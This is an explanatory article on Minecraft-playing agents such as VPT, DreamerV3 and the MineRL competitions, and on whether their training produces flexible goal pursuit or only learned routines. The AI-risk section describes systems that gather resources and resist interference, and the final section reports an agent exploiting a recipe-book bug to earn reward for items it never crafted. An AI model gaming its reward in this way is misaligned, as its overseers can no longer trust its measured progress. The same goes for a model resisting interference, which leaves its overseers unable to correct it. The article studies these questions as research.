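# Minecraft-playing agents as tests of long-horizon, open-ended goal pursuit

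## Why Minecraft is used to test goal pursuit, and what would count as evidence

Minecraft is a video game in which a player explores a three-dimensional world of blocks, digs up materials, and makes tools and buildings from them. AI researchers have used it since the mid-2010s, mostly to study agents (programs that repeatedly observe a situation and act in it) on tasks that take thousands of actions. The best-known task is to find a diamond. A player who starts with nothing must first get about a dozen other items, most of which depend on earlier ones. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) described an OpenAI agent that went a step beyond finding diamonds and crafted a diamond pickaxe. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) described DreamerV3, an agent that learned to find diamonds without any recordings of human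 play.

These agents complete the chain of steps that leads to a diamond, but people disagree about what they have learned. An agent that chops a tree, makes a pickaxe and digs for iron may be choosing each step because a diamond requires it, in which case it would choose differently if the diamond required something else. Or it may have learned a long sequence of responses to familiar sights that ends at a diamond in the kind of world it trained in. As long as nothing unusual happens, its behavior would look the same in either case.

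### The game and its technology tree

Most of the research concerns survival mode, in which players start with nothing and must gather or craft everything they use, while avoiding dangers such as zombies at night and lava underground. The game generates a new world for each run, so a player cannot memorise where the trees and ores are. It sets no objective. Guss, Codel and colleagues (2019), in *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*, counted 371 unique items in the game's hierarchy and estimated that one player would need several hundred hours to cover them all.

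The technology tree is the order in which a player can obtain those items, because the player needs each tool to gather or craft the next. The relevant branch runs from a log to a diamond pickaxe. The right-hand column gives the points an agent earned in the MineRL competitions, described below, the first time it got each item.

| Item | How a player gets it | MineRL reward |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Hit a tree until a block breaks | 1 |
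| Planks | Craft from logs | 2 |
| Stick | Craft from planks | 4 |
| Crafting table | Craft from planks | 4 |
| Wooden pickaxe | Craft from planks and sticks at the table | 8 |
| Stone | Mine with a wooden pickaxe | 16 |
| Furnace | Craft from stone at the table | 32 |
| Stone pickaxe | Craft from stone and sticks at the table | 32 |
| Iron ore | Mine with a stone pickaxe | 64 |
| Iron ingot | Smelt the ore in the furnace, with fuel | 128 |
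| Iron pickaxe | Craft from ingots and sticks at the table | 256 |
| Diamond | Mine with an iron pickaxe | 1024 |
| Diamond pickaxe | Craft from diamonds and sticks at the table | none |

Proficient players take a median of 50 seconds to make a crafting table and 2.3 minutes to make stone tools, according to Baker and colleagues. A diamond pickaxe usually takes them more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions. Players spend much of that time searching for diamonds, since iron is about 20 times as common.

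The chain suits a test of goal pursuit because its early items have little value in themselves. A wooden pickaxe is a poor tool, and someone who wants a diamond makes one only to mine stone. The pickaxe is a subgoal, an intermediate result that is useful because a later result depends on it. The screen doesn't show the connection between wood and diamonds, since a tree looks nothing like a diamond and stands far above one. The game is also easy to modify, so an experimenter can give the agent an item, take one away, or change a recipe.

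### Two ways of controlling the player

The difficulty of the chain depends heavily on the controls. With the native interface, an agent takes 20 keyboard and mouse actions per second and must craft items by opening a menu and dragging ingredients into the right slots with the cursor. Even collecting one log is hard, because an agent already facing a tree must hold the attack button for 60 actions in a row. Baker and colleagues put the chance of a random policy doing this at one half to the power of 60, or about one in a billion billion.

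Most other work uses a simplified set of actions. *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues, 2020) lists the fourteen that MineRL offered. About ten cover movement, looking, hitting and placing. The rest include separate commands for crafting by hand, crafting at a nearby table and smelting at a nearby furnace. An agent that is near a table and has the right ingredients can make a pickaxe with one command. Hafner and colleagues used this action set. They also made blocks easier to break, because a policy that samples its actions at random seldom holds a key down long enough to break one.

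Obtaining a diamond with crafting commands takes less skill at controlling the game than obtaining one with a mouse. But it may not be weaker evidence of goal pursuit, since the agent needs the same items in the same order, and for the same reasons, under both interfaces.

### How agents learn to play

Training changes an agent's policy, the network that maps what the agent sees and remembers to its next action. Formally, the policy gives a probability π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ) for each action a at time t, given all the observations o up to then. An episode is one run of the game, from a fresh start to a time limit or another stopping condition, such as death.

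Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict what a recorded player did in each situation. Training adjusts the network to minimise −Σ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ) over the recordings, which means giving high probability to the actions the player took. The training uses no score and no labels for the player's goals. As Baker and colleagues point out, the network can infer those goals only from past frames. Otherwise, it has to predict the actions without that information.

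In reinforcement learning, the environment returns a number, the reward, after each action, and the training program makes the actions that led to a high total more likely. An agent that never receives a reward has nothing to learn from, and one that acts at random will almost never find a diamond. Researchers therefore often give a milestone reward for each item along the way, as in the table above.

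Neither method writes a goal into the network. In reinforcement learning, the training program computes the reward, and the finished policy can run without it. A network that represents diamonds as a goal would score well, but so would one that has only learned the right habits in the right order. An observer cannot tell from the reward function alone which kind of network the training has produced.

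### From Malmo to the diamond competitions

*The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation* (Johnson, Hofmann and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first widely shared tool for connecting AI agents to Minecraft. The researchers wanted agents that could learn many different tasks, and they chose Minecraft for its complex worlds and endlessly varied play. *Project Malmo* modifies the Java version of the game and provides code that lets a program sense and act in it. Microsoft released it on GitHub in July 2016 (Linn, 2016, *Researchers use Minecraft for AI research*). Much of the early work used toy problems on small, specially made maps.

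The MineRL competitions, which were built on Malmo and ran from 2019 to 2021, moved to full, randomly generated worlds and a single task, ObtainDiamond. Each episode lasted at most 18,000 steps, or 15 minutes of play. The organisers supplied over 60 million frames of recorded human play and allowed each entry only eight million steps of practice, around 110 hours. No agent found a diamond in the first year, although the winner came within an item or two of it (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020, *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning*).

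The organisers wanted general learning methods, but some teams had added small hand-designed routines that relied on knowing what each action meant. To prevent this in 2020, the organisers scrambled every action and inventory reading into a string of 64 numbers with no human-readable meaning (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021, *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*). Again, no agent obtained a diamond.

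Agents found diamonds in the 2021 competition, but only in a new track that dropped the restrictions. Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022) report in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* that this track's winning team designed 20 actions by hand, built an elaborate reward and trained its agent by reinforcement learning over about 2.5 billion frames. The agent found diamonds in 21 of 100 episodes. The runner-up programmed nearly everything by hand, using learning only for chopping trees, and its agent got a diamond in 10% of runs. In the restricted track, the best average score was 76.97, less than the 99 points an agent earns for everything up to the furnace and stone pickaxe.

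These results qualify a figure that later work often uses as a baseline. Baker and colleagues wrote that earlier agents, all using simplified actions, had found diamonds in about 0.1% of 15-minute attempts. The figure comes from *Align-RUDDER*, in which Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2020) rewarded their agent only for the diamond. They took ten human recordings that ended in a diamond, aligned them with a technique biologists use to compare genetic sequences, and extracted 31 sub-tasks that the players had in common. A separate sub-agent learned each sub-task, and a managing agent at first called the sub-agents in the players' order. They also quote a rate of 0.0667% for a later version of Skrynnik and colleagues' method. Both figures are for general learning methods, whereas the competition agent that found 21 diamonds in 100 episodes owed much of its success to its designers' knowledge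 of the game.

Diamond rates are low partly because the success rates of the sub-tasks multiply. With 31 sub-tasks in a row, an agent that succeeds at each one 80% of the time finishes about one attempt in a thousand. An agent can therefore be fairly skilled at every step and still rarely get a diamond. A high rate requires great reliability, whatever produces that reliability.

### Why the question matters for AI risk

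A common argument about the danger of advanced AI has two steps. The first is that training a system to succeed at long and difficult tasks tends to produce one that pursues goals in general and finds new means when the old ones fail. The second is that such a system, if its goal differs from the one its makers intended, will gather resources and resist interference, because almost any goal is easier to reach that way. Minecraft agents can provide evidence about the first step. An agent that makes tools in order to make better tools looks like a small instance of general goal pursuit produced by ordinary training. If it is only repeating a learned sequence of actions, it supports the first step far less. A related worry, goal misgeneralization, concerns agents that stay competent in a new situation while pursuing a goal their trainers did not intend.

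Observers can easily read purpose into simple machinery, even on a very short task. The research group EleutherAI built an environment for alignment research on Minetest, an open-source game much like Minecraft, and trained a simple policy to break wood. To make the task easier, they had the agent dig constantly and rewarded it for having a tree in view and for being near one. Anyone watching would say that the agent looks for trees. It even left the bottom log of a trunk standing and climbed on it to reach the higher ones, which looks like a means to an end. Inside the network, they found units that responded to trees and what seemed to be a steering mechanism. Mirroring a screenshot reversed the direction the agent tended to turn. The researchers did not work out the whole network, and breaking wood is only the first step toward getting a diamond, so the case proves little about longer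 tasks.

### Two descriptions and four tests

An agent pursues subgoals flexibly when it chooses intermediate results because they serve its target, and changes them when the target or the world changes. A learned routine is a sequence of responses triggered by familiar situations, and an agent can follow one without representing the target it usually leads to. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to create a situation in which they lead to different behaviour.

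Suppose an agent has trained to find diamonds, always starting with nothing, and now begins an episode with an iron pickaxe.

This is a shortcut, since the pickaxe is the last tool the agent needs. A flexible agent should walk past the trees and dig. An agent with a routine should chop wood as usual, because a fresh world with trees in it is what has always set off the chopping. Two things complicate the reading. A prudent player might take some wood anyway, for a spare tool. More seriously, an agent that trained on milestone rewards was paid for the log. On the MineRL scale the items below the iron pickaxe are worth 291 points together, so an agent that flexibly pursued the total score would chop the tree as well. The experimenter has to say which target is in question before the result means anything. (If the target is a diamond pickaxe, the agent still needs wood for sticks and a table,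 and can skip only the stone and iron.)

A tester could then give the same agent a new target, such as a bed, which takes wool and wood, so the pickaxe is no help. An agent that pursues goals flexibly would put the pickaxe away and look for sheep, whereas one following a routine tied to the pickaxe would go underground. The test requires a way to tell the agent what the target is, and many of these policies have none. The VPT models, for instance, respond to past observations and take no instructions. Retraining the agent on beds avoids this problem, but then the experiment measures how fast the agent learns.

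One way to test goal pursuit is to change the game's rules while keeping the goal the same. Suppose only a stone pickaxe could break diamond ore. After failing with an iron pickaxe, a flexible agent would go back and make a stone one, even though this reverses its usual order. An agent following a routine would keep hitting the ore or wander off. But an agent could also fail because it has not worked out the new rule, even if it is pursuing the diamond. The MineRL organisers changed the game's textures and the effects of actions, but they retrained every entry from scratch in the altered game. Their results therefore apply to learning methods and do not show how an already trained policy handles a change.

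A setback takes away something the agent had, such as an iron pickaxe that falls into lava just above the diamonds. An agent pursuing the diamonds flexibly would work out what it now lacks. If it still has three iron ingots and two sticks, it needs only a crafting table to make another pickaxe, and otherwise it must go back to an earlier step. An agent following a fixed routine would keep digging with its bare hands. Recovery does not by itself show that the agent is pursuing the diamonds, because a policy that responds to its inventory will make a pickaxe whenever it has the ingredients and no pickaxe, and it need not represent the diamonds to do so. Losses are informative when they seldom or never happened in training.

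The two descriptions are the ends of a range, and an agent can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a hand-written script that checks the inventory and goes after the next item on a fixed list would skip chopping trees if it already had an iron pickaxe, and would make another pickaxe if it lost that one. It would fail if it were asked for a bed or if a recipe changed. A learned policy could be at the same point on the range, or nearer to either end.

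An agent's success at the original task does not show where it falls on that range. The 2021 entry, whose makers had programmed most of the steps by hand, found diamonds in a tenth of its runs, about a hundred times the rate that Patil and colleagues reported for an agent that had learned its sub-tasks.

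## Observation without a task: how the VPT foundation model plays

To study the VPT foundation model, Baker and colleagues put it in fresh Minecraft worlds, gave it no task and watched. The model had learned only by copying videos of people playing and had not yet been trained with rewards, so its play shows how far up the technology tree imitation alone can take an agent.

### From recorded play to a cloned policy

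Online videos show what happened on the player's screen but not the keypresses needed for behavioural cloning. Baker and colleagues therefore paid contractors $20 an hour to play Minecraft and recorded their keypresses and mouse movements. Most of the time the contractors played survival mode as they normally would. The researchers used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the action behind each frame of a video. It takes in 128 frames (6.4 seconds) at a time, including frames that come after the action it is inferring. On recordings held back from training, it got 90.6% of keypresses right and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement.

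Searches for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" turned up about 270,000 hours of video. Much of it was unsuitable, because it came from another game mode or had a logo or the player's face over the picture. Workers sorted 8,800 still images into usable and unusable ones, and a classifier that learned from their choices cut the collection to about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model then labelled this video with actions, and the policy trained on the result. For a video of T frames, training minimises the usual cloning objective, with inferred actions in place of recorded ones:

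Σ −log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ), where aₜ comes from p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T).

Here p is the inverse dynamics model, which, unlike the policy, also has the frames after time t.

Those later frames make the inverse dynamics model's task much easier. Suppose a player is standing in front of a tree. If the next few frames show the trunk cracking, the player was holding down the attack button, whatever the reason. A policy has to predict the action before any cracks appear, so it must estimate whether the player will chop the tree or walk past it. OpenAI's announcement of the work describes cloning as inferring both what a person wants to do and how to do it. Inferring a past action requires knowing only how the game responds to the controls. In Baker and colleagues' comparison, the inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data as a policy cloned from the same recordings.

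The main policy has 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Training went through the video 30 times and took about nine days on 720 graphics processors. The policy receives the screen image, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, and has a short memory of earlier images.

### An hour in a fresh world

Baker and colleagues averaged their results over 2,500 episodes, each lasting 60 minutes, or 72,000 actions. When the agent died, it lost its items and reappeared near its starting point, as a human player would, and the episode continued.

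The model chopped down trees, crafted the logs into planks and sometimes turned the planks into a crafting table. It made sticks, gathered flowers and turned them into dye, killed zombies at night, hunted animals, ate berries and mushrooms, and swam. It found villages and took rare items from the chests there. It also learned pillar jumping, in which a player rises on a column of blocks by repeatedly jumping and placing a block underneath.

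But the model crafted very little. It made 0.19 crafting tables per episode, or about one every five hours, while the contractors made 5.44 per hour. It never made a wooden pickaxe, which requires putting the table on the ground, opening it and using its menu. The training videos included later steps it could have copied, such as smelting with furnaces.

Later researchers have said less about the model's free play, because most of them wanted agents that follow instructions. Cai, Zhang and colleagues describe the released model as able to explore freely. In *GROOT* (2023), they ran it and several other agents on 30 tasks, such as collecting wood and building a snow golem, and asked players to judge which of two 30-second clips fitted a task better. The VPT models could not receive the task, so their ratings reflect how often their usual behaviour happened to match it. The foundation model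 rated slightly above the version trained by reinforcement learning to get diamonds, and slightly below a version trained further to imitate early-game video. On one of the two rating scales, each gap was 1.5 points and each rating had an uncertainty of 0.8 or 0.9, so this order is likely but not certain.

For *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) recorded 15 million frames of several VPT models playing, as training data for a new agent. To vary the recordings, they randomly switched between models partway through, reset the playing agent's memory and turned it to face new directions. This suggests that a single model playing undisturbed gave less variety than they wanted.

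### Further cloning on narrower play

The foundation model learned from players at every stage of the game. Baker and colleagues then fine-tuned it by behavioral cloning on two narrower sets of gameplay and compared the resulting models with the original.

| | Early-game video | House-building play |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | About 3,000 hours | About 420 hours |
| Source | First five minutes of online videos about new worlds | Contractors with ten minutes to build a basic house |
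| Action labels | Inferred | Recorded |
| Logs | 4.3 times as many | 7 times |
| Planks | 6.1 times | 59 times |
| Crafting tables | 2.5 times | 213 times |
| New items | None | Wooden and stone tools |

The early-game videos were part of the 70,000 hours the model had already seen. More training on them made it do the same things more often but taught it nothing new. After training on house-building play, it made wooden tools, used them to mine stone and then made stone tools.

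The contractors were supposed to build houses, and many of them spent their first two minutes making a wooden pickaxe and a set of stone tools. The model copied this opening well but was much less successful with the houses. OpenAI mentions "some rudimentary shelter construction" that appeared sometimes. This difference is what one would expect of a learned routine, although houses are also harder to copy, because each player builds a different one while nearly everyone makes a pickaxe the same way.

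The number of crafting tables also looks oddly high for an agent that makes them to get tools. If the comparison used the standard 60-minute episodes, 213 times the original rate is about 40 tables an hour, over seven times the contractors' rate. A player has little reason to make so many, because they can keep using the same table or pick it up and carry it. The figure of 40 is an estimate from two published numbers, but if it is roughly right, the model was probably repeating the opening of the recordings over and over.

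Watching the foundation model play without a task would also lead an observer to underestimate what it had learned. Its performance in free play stopped improving about a third of the way through the original training. Yet when Baker and colleagues took copies of the model from different points in that training and trained each one to imitate contractors' recordings of house-building, the later copies did better. Only the model that had first trained on all 70,000 hours of video made stone tools. The recordings brought out skills that the model had partly learned from the video.

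*NitroGen*, a later project on game-playing agents, found a smaller benefit of the same kind. It left one game out of the initial training, then fine-tuned the agent on that game. With only 30 hours of fine-tuning data, the agent's task-completion rate was up to 52% higher than an agent's trained from scratch.

### Larger models played worse at first

Baker and colleagues also trained smaller policies, with 71 million and 248 million parameters. In free play, the smallest did best and made a few wooden tools, which the 0.5-billion-parameter model never did. This was surprising because the smallest model was the worst at predicting players' actions in online videos, which all three were trained to do. After further cloning on house-building play, the order reversed and the largest model played best.

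The researchers' explanation is that the online videos looked slightly different from the game in which they tested the agents. A larger model can fit its training videos more closely, including visual details that are absent from the test game. The contractors played on the same game engine used for testing, so their recordings offer a way to check this explanation. Before the house-building stage, the smallest model was the best at predicting the contractors' actions. After seven passes through the online videos, the largest model began to get worse at predicting the contractors' actions, even as it kept improving on the online videos.

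After only a few steps of training on house-building play, all three models became much better at predicting the contractors' other recordings, which contained no house-building sessions. The largest model became the best at this. A few steps is very little training for learning a new way of playing, but it may be enough to adjust to footage that looks different.

The researchers do not regard this as conclusive. The contractors may have played differently from people who post videos, in which case the models could have been adjusting to the contractors' style. The comparison was also uneven because the largest model made 30 passes through the video and the others made 15. Newer work suggests that size itself is not harmful. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) used more than 8,300 hours of high-quality human play and reports that its best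 cloned model is competitive with people in a variety of 3D games.

### Why the model made so few crafting tables

Perhaps the foundation model made few crafting tables because nothing kept it working toward one. Cloning trains a policy to predict the player's action in the next twentieth of a second, which it can do quite well without any lasting aim. If the recent frames show a player hitting a tree, the most likely next action is to hit it again, so the policy keeps chopping for a while. After the log drops, the next action is harder to predict from the recent frames, because some players would open the crafting menu and others would go on to the next tree or walk away. A policy that relied on recent frames would chop well but rarely craft, as the foundation model did.

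The house-building results complicate this explanation. After a short period of further cloning, the same network completed a much longer chain and made stone tools. It had either acquired an aim or learned enough new cues to complete the chain without one.

Another possibility is that the model copied a mixture of many players' aims. Cai and colleagues give the example of players who come to a tree and either chop it down or go around it to explore. If g stands for a player's aim, a policy that copies all of them learns

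π(a | o) = Σ p(g | o) π(a | o, g),

which is an average of what players with different aims would do, weighted by how likely each aim is given what has happened so far. Even a perfect copy of this mixture would make tables only as often as the players in the videos did in similar situations. The contractors would then be the wrong standard of comparison. Cai and colleagues also speculate that VPT learned "overly smooth" behaviour because it had no information about goals during cloning. STEVE-1, which started from VPT, needed a much stronger setting than GROOT to make its behaviour depend on the goal, and GROOT had trained with goals from the start.

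Training on early-game video is a fairly clean test of this idea because it changed the mixture of players but not the source of the video or the labelling method. Most people need a crafting table in the first five minutes of a new world, so if mixed aims were the main problem, the model should have come much closer to the contractors. Its rate rose from 0.19 tables an hour to about 0.48, which is still less than a tenth of theirs. Mixed aims therefore probably account for only part of the gap.

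Some later agents avoid the problem by taking the task as an input. One is Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) present in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. They claim a substantial improvement over VPT's cloned agents using a hundredth of the data, but they also changed much else, so the comparison cannot show how much the task input contributed.

The model may also have failed because small mistakes accumulated, as happened early in the VPT project. People do nothing in 35% of frames, for instance while they wait for something to finish, but early versions of the policy often did nothing in more than 95%. A few idle frames look like the start of a break, so the policy probably predicted that the player would stay idle, and each idle frame it produced reinforced that prediction. After Baker and colleagues removed idle frames from the training data, the policy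 crafted more. Someone watching the earlier version could have mistaken this compounding copying error for a lack of interest in doing anything.

Small mistakes add up quickly over 970 actions, the median number a proficient player needs to make a crafting table. Suppose that people never slip and that one slip ruins an attempt. Slipping about once every 290 actions would then be enough to reduce the human rate of 5.44 tables an hour to the model's 0.19. Real slips are usually easier to recover from, so the model's error rate would have to be higher, though not necessarily very high.

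Differences between the videos and the test game would cause more mistakes, probably most of all in the crafting menus, where items are barely recognisable at a resolution of 128 by 128 pixels. This could help explain why training on house-building play raised the number of crafting tables so much more than training on early-game video did, since only the house-building play matched the appearance of the test game. But the house-building data also had recorded rather than inferred actions, and its players had all been given the same task.

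Inaccurate labels are the least likely of these causes. In a separate test, the researchers trained inverse dynamics models on different amounts of contractor play and used each model to label the early-game video. Policies cloned from the labeled video crafted more as the amount of contractor play rose to 100 hours, and hardly any more after that. Matching the game's appearance is not enough either. Small policies cloned directly from up to 1,000 hours of contractor play, which had the right appearance and correct labels, made no crafting tables.

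Mistakes and visual mismatch probably explain more of the gap than mixed aims do. Further behavioral cloning on the contractors' ordinary play would test this better, because it would match the game's appearance without giving every player the same job. If the number of crafting tables rose as sharply as it did after cloning on house-building play, a shared aim could not explain the increase.

Even a complete explanation of the low rate would not show whether the model made its few tables as subgoals. It might make planks in order to make a table, or it might make a table because tables often follow planks in the videos. Cloning gives both policies the same score if they predict the same actions. The agent also has no assigned target to judge its choices against, so if it chops down a tree and then swims across a lake, an observer cannot tell whether it has given up on a crafting table or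 was never going to make one.

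## Training with a reward for each item: VPT's diamond pickaxe

After watching the VPT models play without a task, Baker and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train several copies to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. One copy, which had never got further than a crafting table before this training, learned to make an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of its episodes and sometimes a diamond one. But the researchers had rewarded it for every item along the way, so people can reasonably disagree about how much of the plan was the agent's own.

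### The training set-up

Each episode began in a new world with an empty inventory and lasted 12,000 actions through the native interface, less than half the time proficient players usually need to make a diamond pickaxe. To reduce computation, the researchers used the 248-million-parameter version of the model. A run took about six days on 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs, most of which were running the game. The agent played roughly 1.4 million episodes (the paper's main text gives 1.3 million), or about 27 years of continuous play.

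The learning method was phasic policy gradient, which alternates between two phases and uses a value function, an extra output of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come. In the first phase, the training program compares the reward that followed each action with the value function's estimate, then makes actions that did better than expected more likely and those that did worse less likely. It limits how much each update can change the policy, because a large change based on a small sample of play can ruin it. In the second phase, the program holds the policy nearly still and trains the value function further on the same recordings, so the agent learns more from each hour of play.

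Cloning doesn't produce a value function, so the researchers had to train one from scratch. They set its initial weights to zero because random weights seemed to cause destructive updates early in training.

### What the agent earned

Baker and colleagues designed the rewards by working backwards down the technology tree from the diamond pickaxe, which takes three diamonds and two sticks. They then added coal, which can fuel a furnace, and torches, which give light and keep enemies from appearing. They rewarded the agent for eight logs, although the listed items require only five, because spare wood is useful.

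| Group | Items, with the number rewarded | Points for each kind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and stone | 8 logs, 20 planks, 16 sticks, 1 crafting table, 1 wooden pickaxe, 11 cobblestones, 1 stone pickaxe, 1 furnace | 1 | 8 |
| Coal | 5 coal, 16 torches | 2 | 4 |
| Iron | 3 iron ore, 3 iron ingots, 1 iron pickaxe | 4 | 12 |
| Diamonds | First 3 diamonds | 8 | 8 |
| Diamond pickaxe | First diamond pickaxe | 8 | 8 |

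Players get cobblestone by mining stone. The reward scheme splits the points for each kind of item evenly over the number of those items it rewards, so a log earns 1/8 of a point and an iron ingot 4/3. Without this division, the agent might have gone on making planks when it should have been making a table. The total up to the first diamond pickaxe is 40 points. After that, each further diamond earns 8/3 points and each further diamond pickaxe 8, without limit.

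OpenAI says it used these milestone rewards "to make this task tractable", but long gaps remain between them. After making an iron pickaxe, people often take more than 10,000 actions, most of an episode, to find a diamond.

The rewards can also be misleading, as the researchers show with the crafting table. An agent that has just made a wooden pickaxe is standing next to its table. The quickest way to earn the next point is to leave the table behind and dig straight down for cobblestone, but then the agent has nowhere to make a stone pickaxe. It would do better to spend a few seconds picking up the table first, because it needs a table to get the stone pickaxe, the furnace and everything that depends on them, which are worth 30 of the 40 points.

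Picking up the table earns nothing, because the researchers rewarded only one table and the agent has already received that reward. An agent will learn to pick it up only if training connects the few lost seconds with rewards that come much later. This depends partly on the discount factor, which sets the weight given to later rewards.

### The penalty for drifting from human play

An agent has to vary its actions to find new rewards. The usual way to encourage this is an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the choice of actions random. This works when there are few actions or frequent rewards, but in this task the rewards are far apart and the agent chooses among 8,461 button combinations as well as mouse movements.

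Baker and colleagues replaced the entropy bonus with a KL penalty, which they added to the quantity that training minimises:

L = ρ KL(π_pt, π_θ), where KL(p, q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)].

Here π_pt is the frozen policy from before reinforcement learning, π_θ is the policy being trained, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum runs over the possible actions a. The penalty is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge.

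The two kinds of exploration are closely related, because the entropy of a policy over N possible actions is log N minus its KL divergence from uniformly random choice. An entropy bonus therefore pulls an undecided agent toward random play, while the KL penalty pulls it toward what a person might do. A person who has just mined iron ore is far more likely than a random policy to open a furnace.

Because of the order of the two policies in the formula, the penalty is large when the trained policy abandons anything the frozen policy did fairly often, even if that behavior has not yet earned any reward. Suppose the frozen policy opens the furnace one time in ten in some situation. If the trained policy lets that chance fall to one in a thousand, the penalty before multiplying by ρ is about 0.37. At one in a million it is about 1.06, and it keeps growing as the chance approaches zero. If the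 order were reversed, the penalty would never exceed 0.11, even if the trained policy stopped opening the furnace entirely.

When ρ was too high, the agent could not improve its score, and when it was too low, the penalty did not protect the model's skills. The researchers therefore started ρ at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each of roughly 4,000 training iterations. At that rate, ρ halved about every 1,390 iterations and ended near 0.2 × 0.9995⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.027. With enough iterations, this decay would in principle let the agent move as far from human play as earning the rewards requires, but the run ended while the penalty still pulled the agent weakly toward human play.

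### Four starting conditions

Baker and colleagues compared four versions of the training. The early-game model is the one they had further cloned on early-game video.

| Starting policy | Exploration term | Average reward | Furthest progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | Entropy bonus | Almost none | Occasional sticks |
| Foundation model | KL penalty | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces |
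| Early-game model | KL penalty | About 25 | Diamond pickaxe |
| Early-game model | None | At most about 4 | Crafting tables |

The agent that started from a random network never learned to collect logs reliably. It got its few sticks by breaking leaves, which takes no tools and no wood. The agent that started from the foundation model learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces with rewards for the same kinds of items. So the rewards were not enough by themselves, and the second agent's ability to collect the items came largely from human play.

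The foundation-model agent never learned to smelt the ore into ingots. The researchers think its chance of doing so was too low at the start, even when it had all the ingredients. If an agent smelts iron once in a million episodes, it will probably do so only once or twice in the whole run, which is too few times for it to learn much from.

Starting from the early-game model solved this problem, although in free play the early-game videos had only made the model repeat what it could already do. Those videos probably made the first steps more reliable, so the agent reached the furnace more often and with more time left. They may also have made the agent more likely to smelt iron, since some players do so within their first five minutes.

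In a preliminary comparison of starting models, the one cloned on house-building play could already make stone tools and earned more reward at first. But after 800,000 episodes, the agent that started from the early-game model had overtaken it and was showing signs of smelting iron. The house-builders had worked mainly with wood, sand and dirt, and used at most stone tools. Copying them may have made the model lose some of what it had learned about furnaces from the online videos, though the researchers didn't test this.

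The VPT researchers trained each version only once because of the cost. They argue that deep learning results tend to vary little between runs, but this is less reassuring here than it would be for behavioral cloning. Getting past smelting depends on a rare event happening often enough to learn from, so a second run from the foundation model might have got past it by luck. The preliminary run from the early-game model used different settings and also began to smelt, which gives some support to the early-game result. The foundation model's failure is based on a single run.

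### Losing skills before they earn anything

The fourth condition removed the KL penalty to test its effect. Progress stopped after about 100,000 episodes, when the agent had learned to get only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, the four items that the early-game model could already get.

Baker and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while it trains on something else. The foundation model was trained on videos of players smelting iron, so it may have had some ability to smelt that never showed in free play. But at the start of reinforcement learning, no episode reached the furnace stage. All the updates came from chopping trees and making planks, and they changed weights that the network also used for smelting. By the time the agent could reach a furnace, it may have lost any tendency to use one.

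The comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect of the penalty. With the standard learning rate, which sets the size of each update, the agent without the penalty did not learn to collect logs. The researchers tried five rates and reported the best, which was about a seventh of the standard one. They suspect that the penalty also stabilises early training, when the value function is still poor. The published settings list an entropy bonus only for the random start, so the agent without the penalty seems to have had nothing to encourage exploration. It may have failed because it forgot how to make a wooden pickaxe, or because it settled on four reliable sources of points and stopped trying anything else.

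Experiments on other games make forgetting the more likely explanation. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) measured forgetting directly in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*. In one experiment, they used Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player moves through a series of rooms. They first trained an agent only on the rooms from the seventh onward, then trained it on the whole game from the beginning. They kept testing it in the seventh room while it learned the early ones. Its success there fell sharply before it reached that room again in training, and later practice did not fully restore it.

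They found a closer parallel to VPT in NetHack, a game of exploring dungeons. They started from a policy that another team had trained to imitate a hand-written program. The policy rarely left the first level, and further training with rewards alone made it worse. When they added a KL penalty that compared the two policies in the same order as VPT's, the score rose from about 5,000 points to more than 10,000.

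Such a penalty does not protect every skill equally. Wołczyk and colleagues computed it in situations the agent reached during training, so it poorly preserved the agent's skill at a box-pushing puzzle deeper in the dungeon. Regularly rehearsing examples from the original training preserved that skill better. If the VPT penalty also used only the agent's own episodes, as is usual, it could protect smelting only indirectly until the agent began to reach furnaces. This may be another reason the foundation-model agent never learned to smelt despite the penalty.

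*Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) describes DECKARD, an agent from a separate Minecraft project. Its designers trained copies of VPT to collect particular items. They left most of VPT's weights unchanged and trained small added layers, which should limit forgetting. Even so, they report that their experiments "reaffirmed the importance" of a KL penalty that fades during training.

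Forgetting is relevant to whether these agents pursue subgoals. An agent that understood that the pickaxe required smelted iron would have a reason to retain the skill of smelting before it could use it. But the training method adjusts the network only according to rewards the agent has already received, so the researchers had to add the penalty to preserve skills that would be useful later.

### A crafting table that was not there

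*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason for the foundation-model agent's failure. It reports that the agent had found a fault in how the training program counted items. Minecraft's recipe book is a menu from which a player can choose something to craft. If the player clicks on an item and closes the inventory before the ingredients move into place, the item appears in the inventory without having been made. It can't be used, and the game doesn't record any crafting, but the training program counted it and gave the agent the reward.

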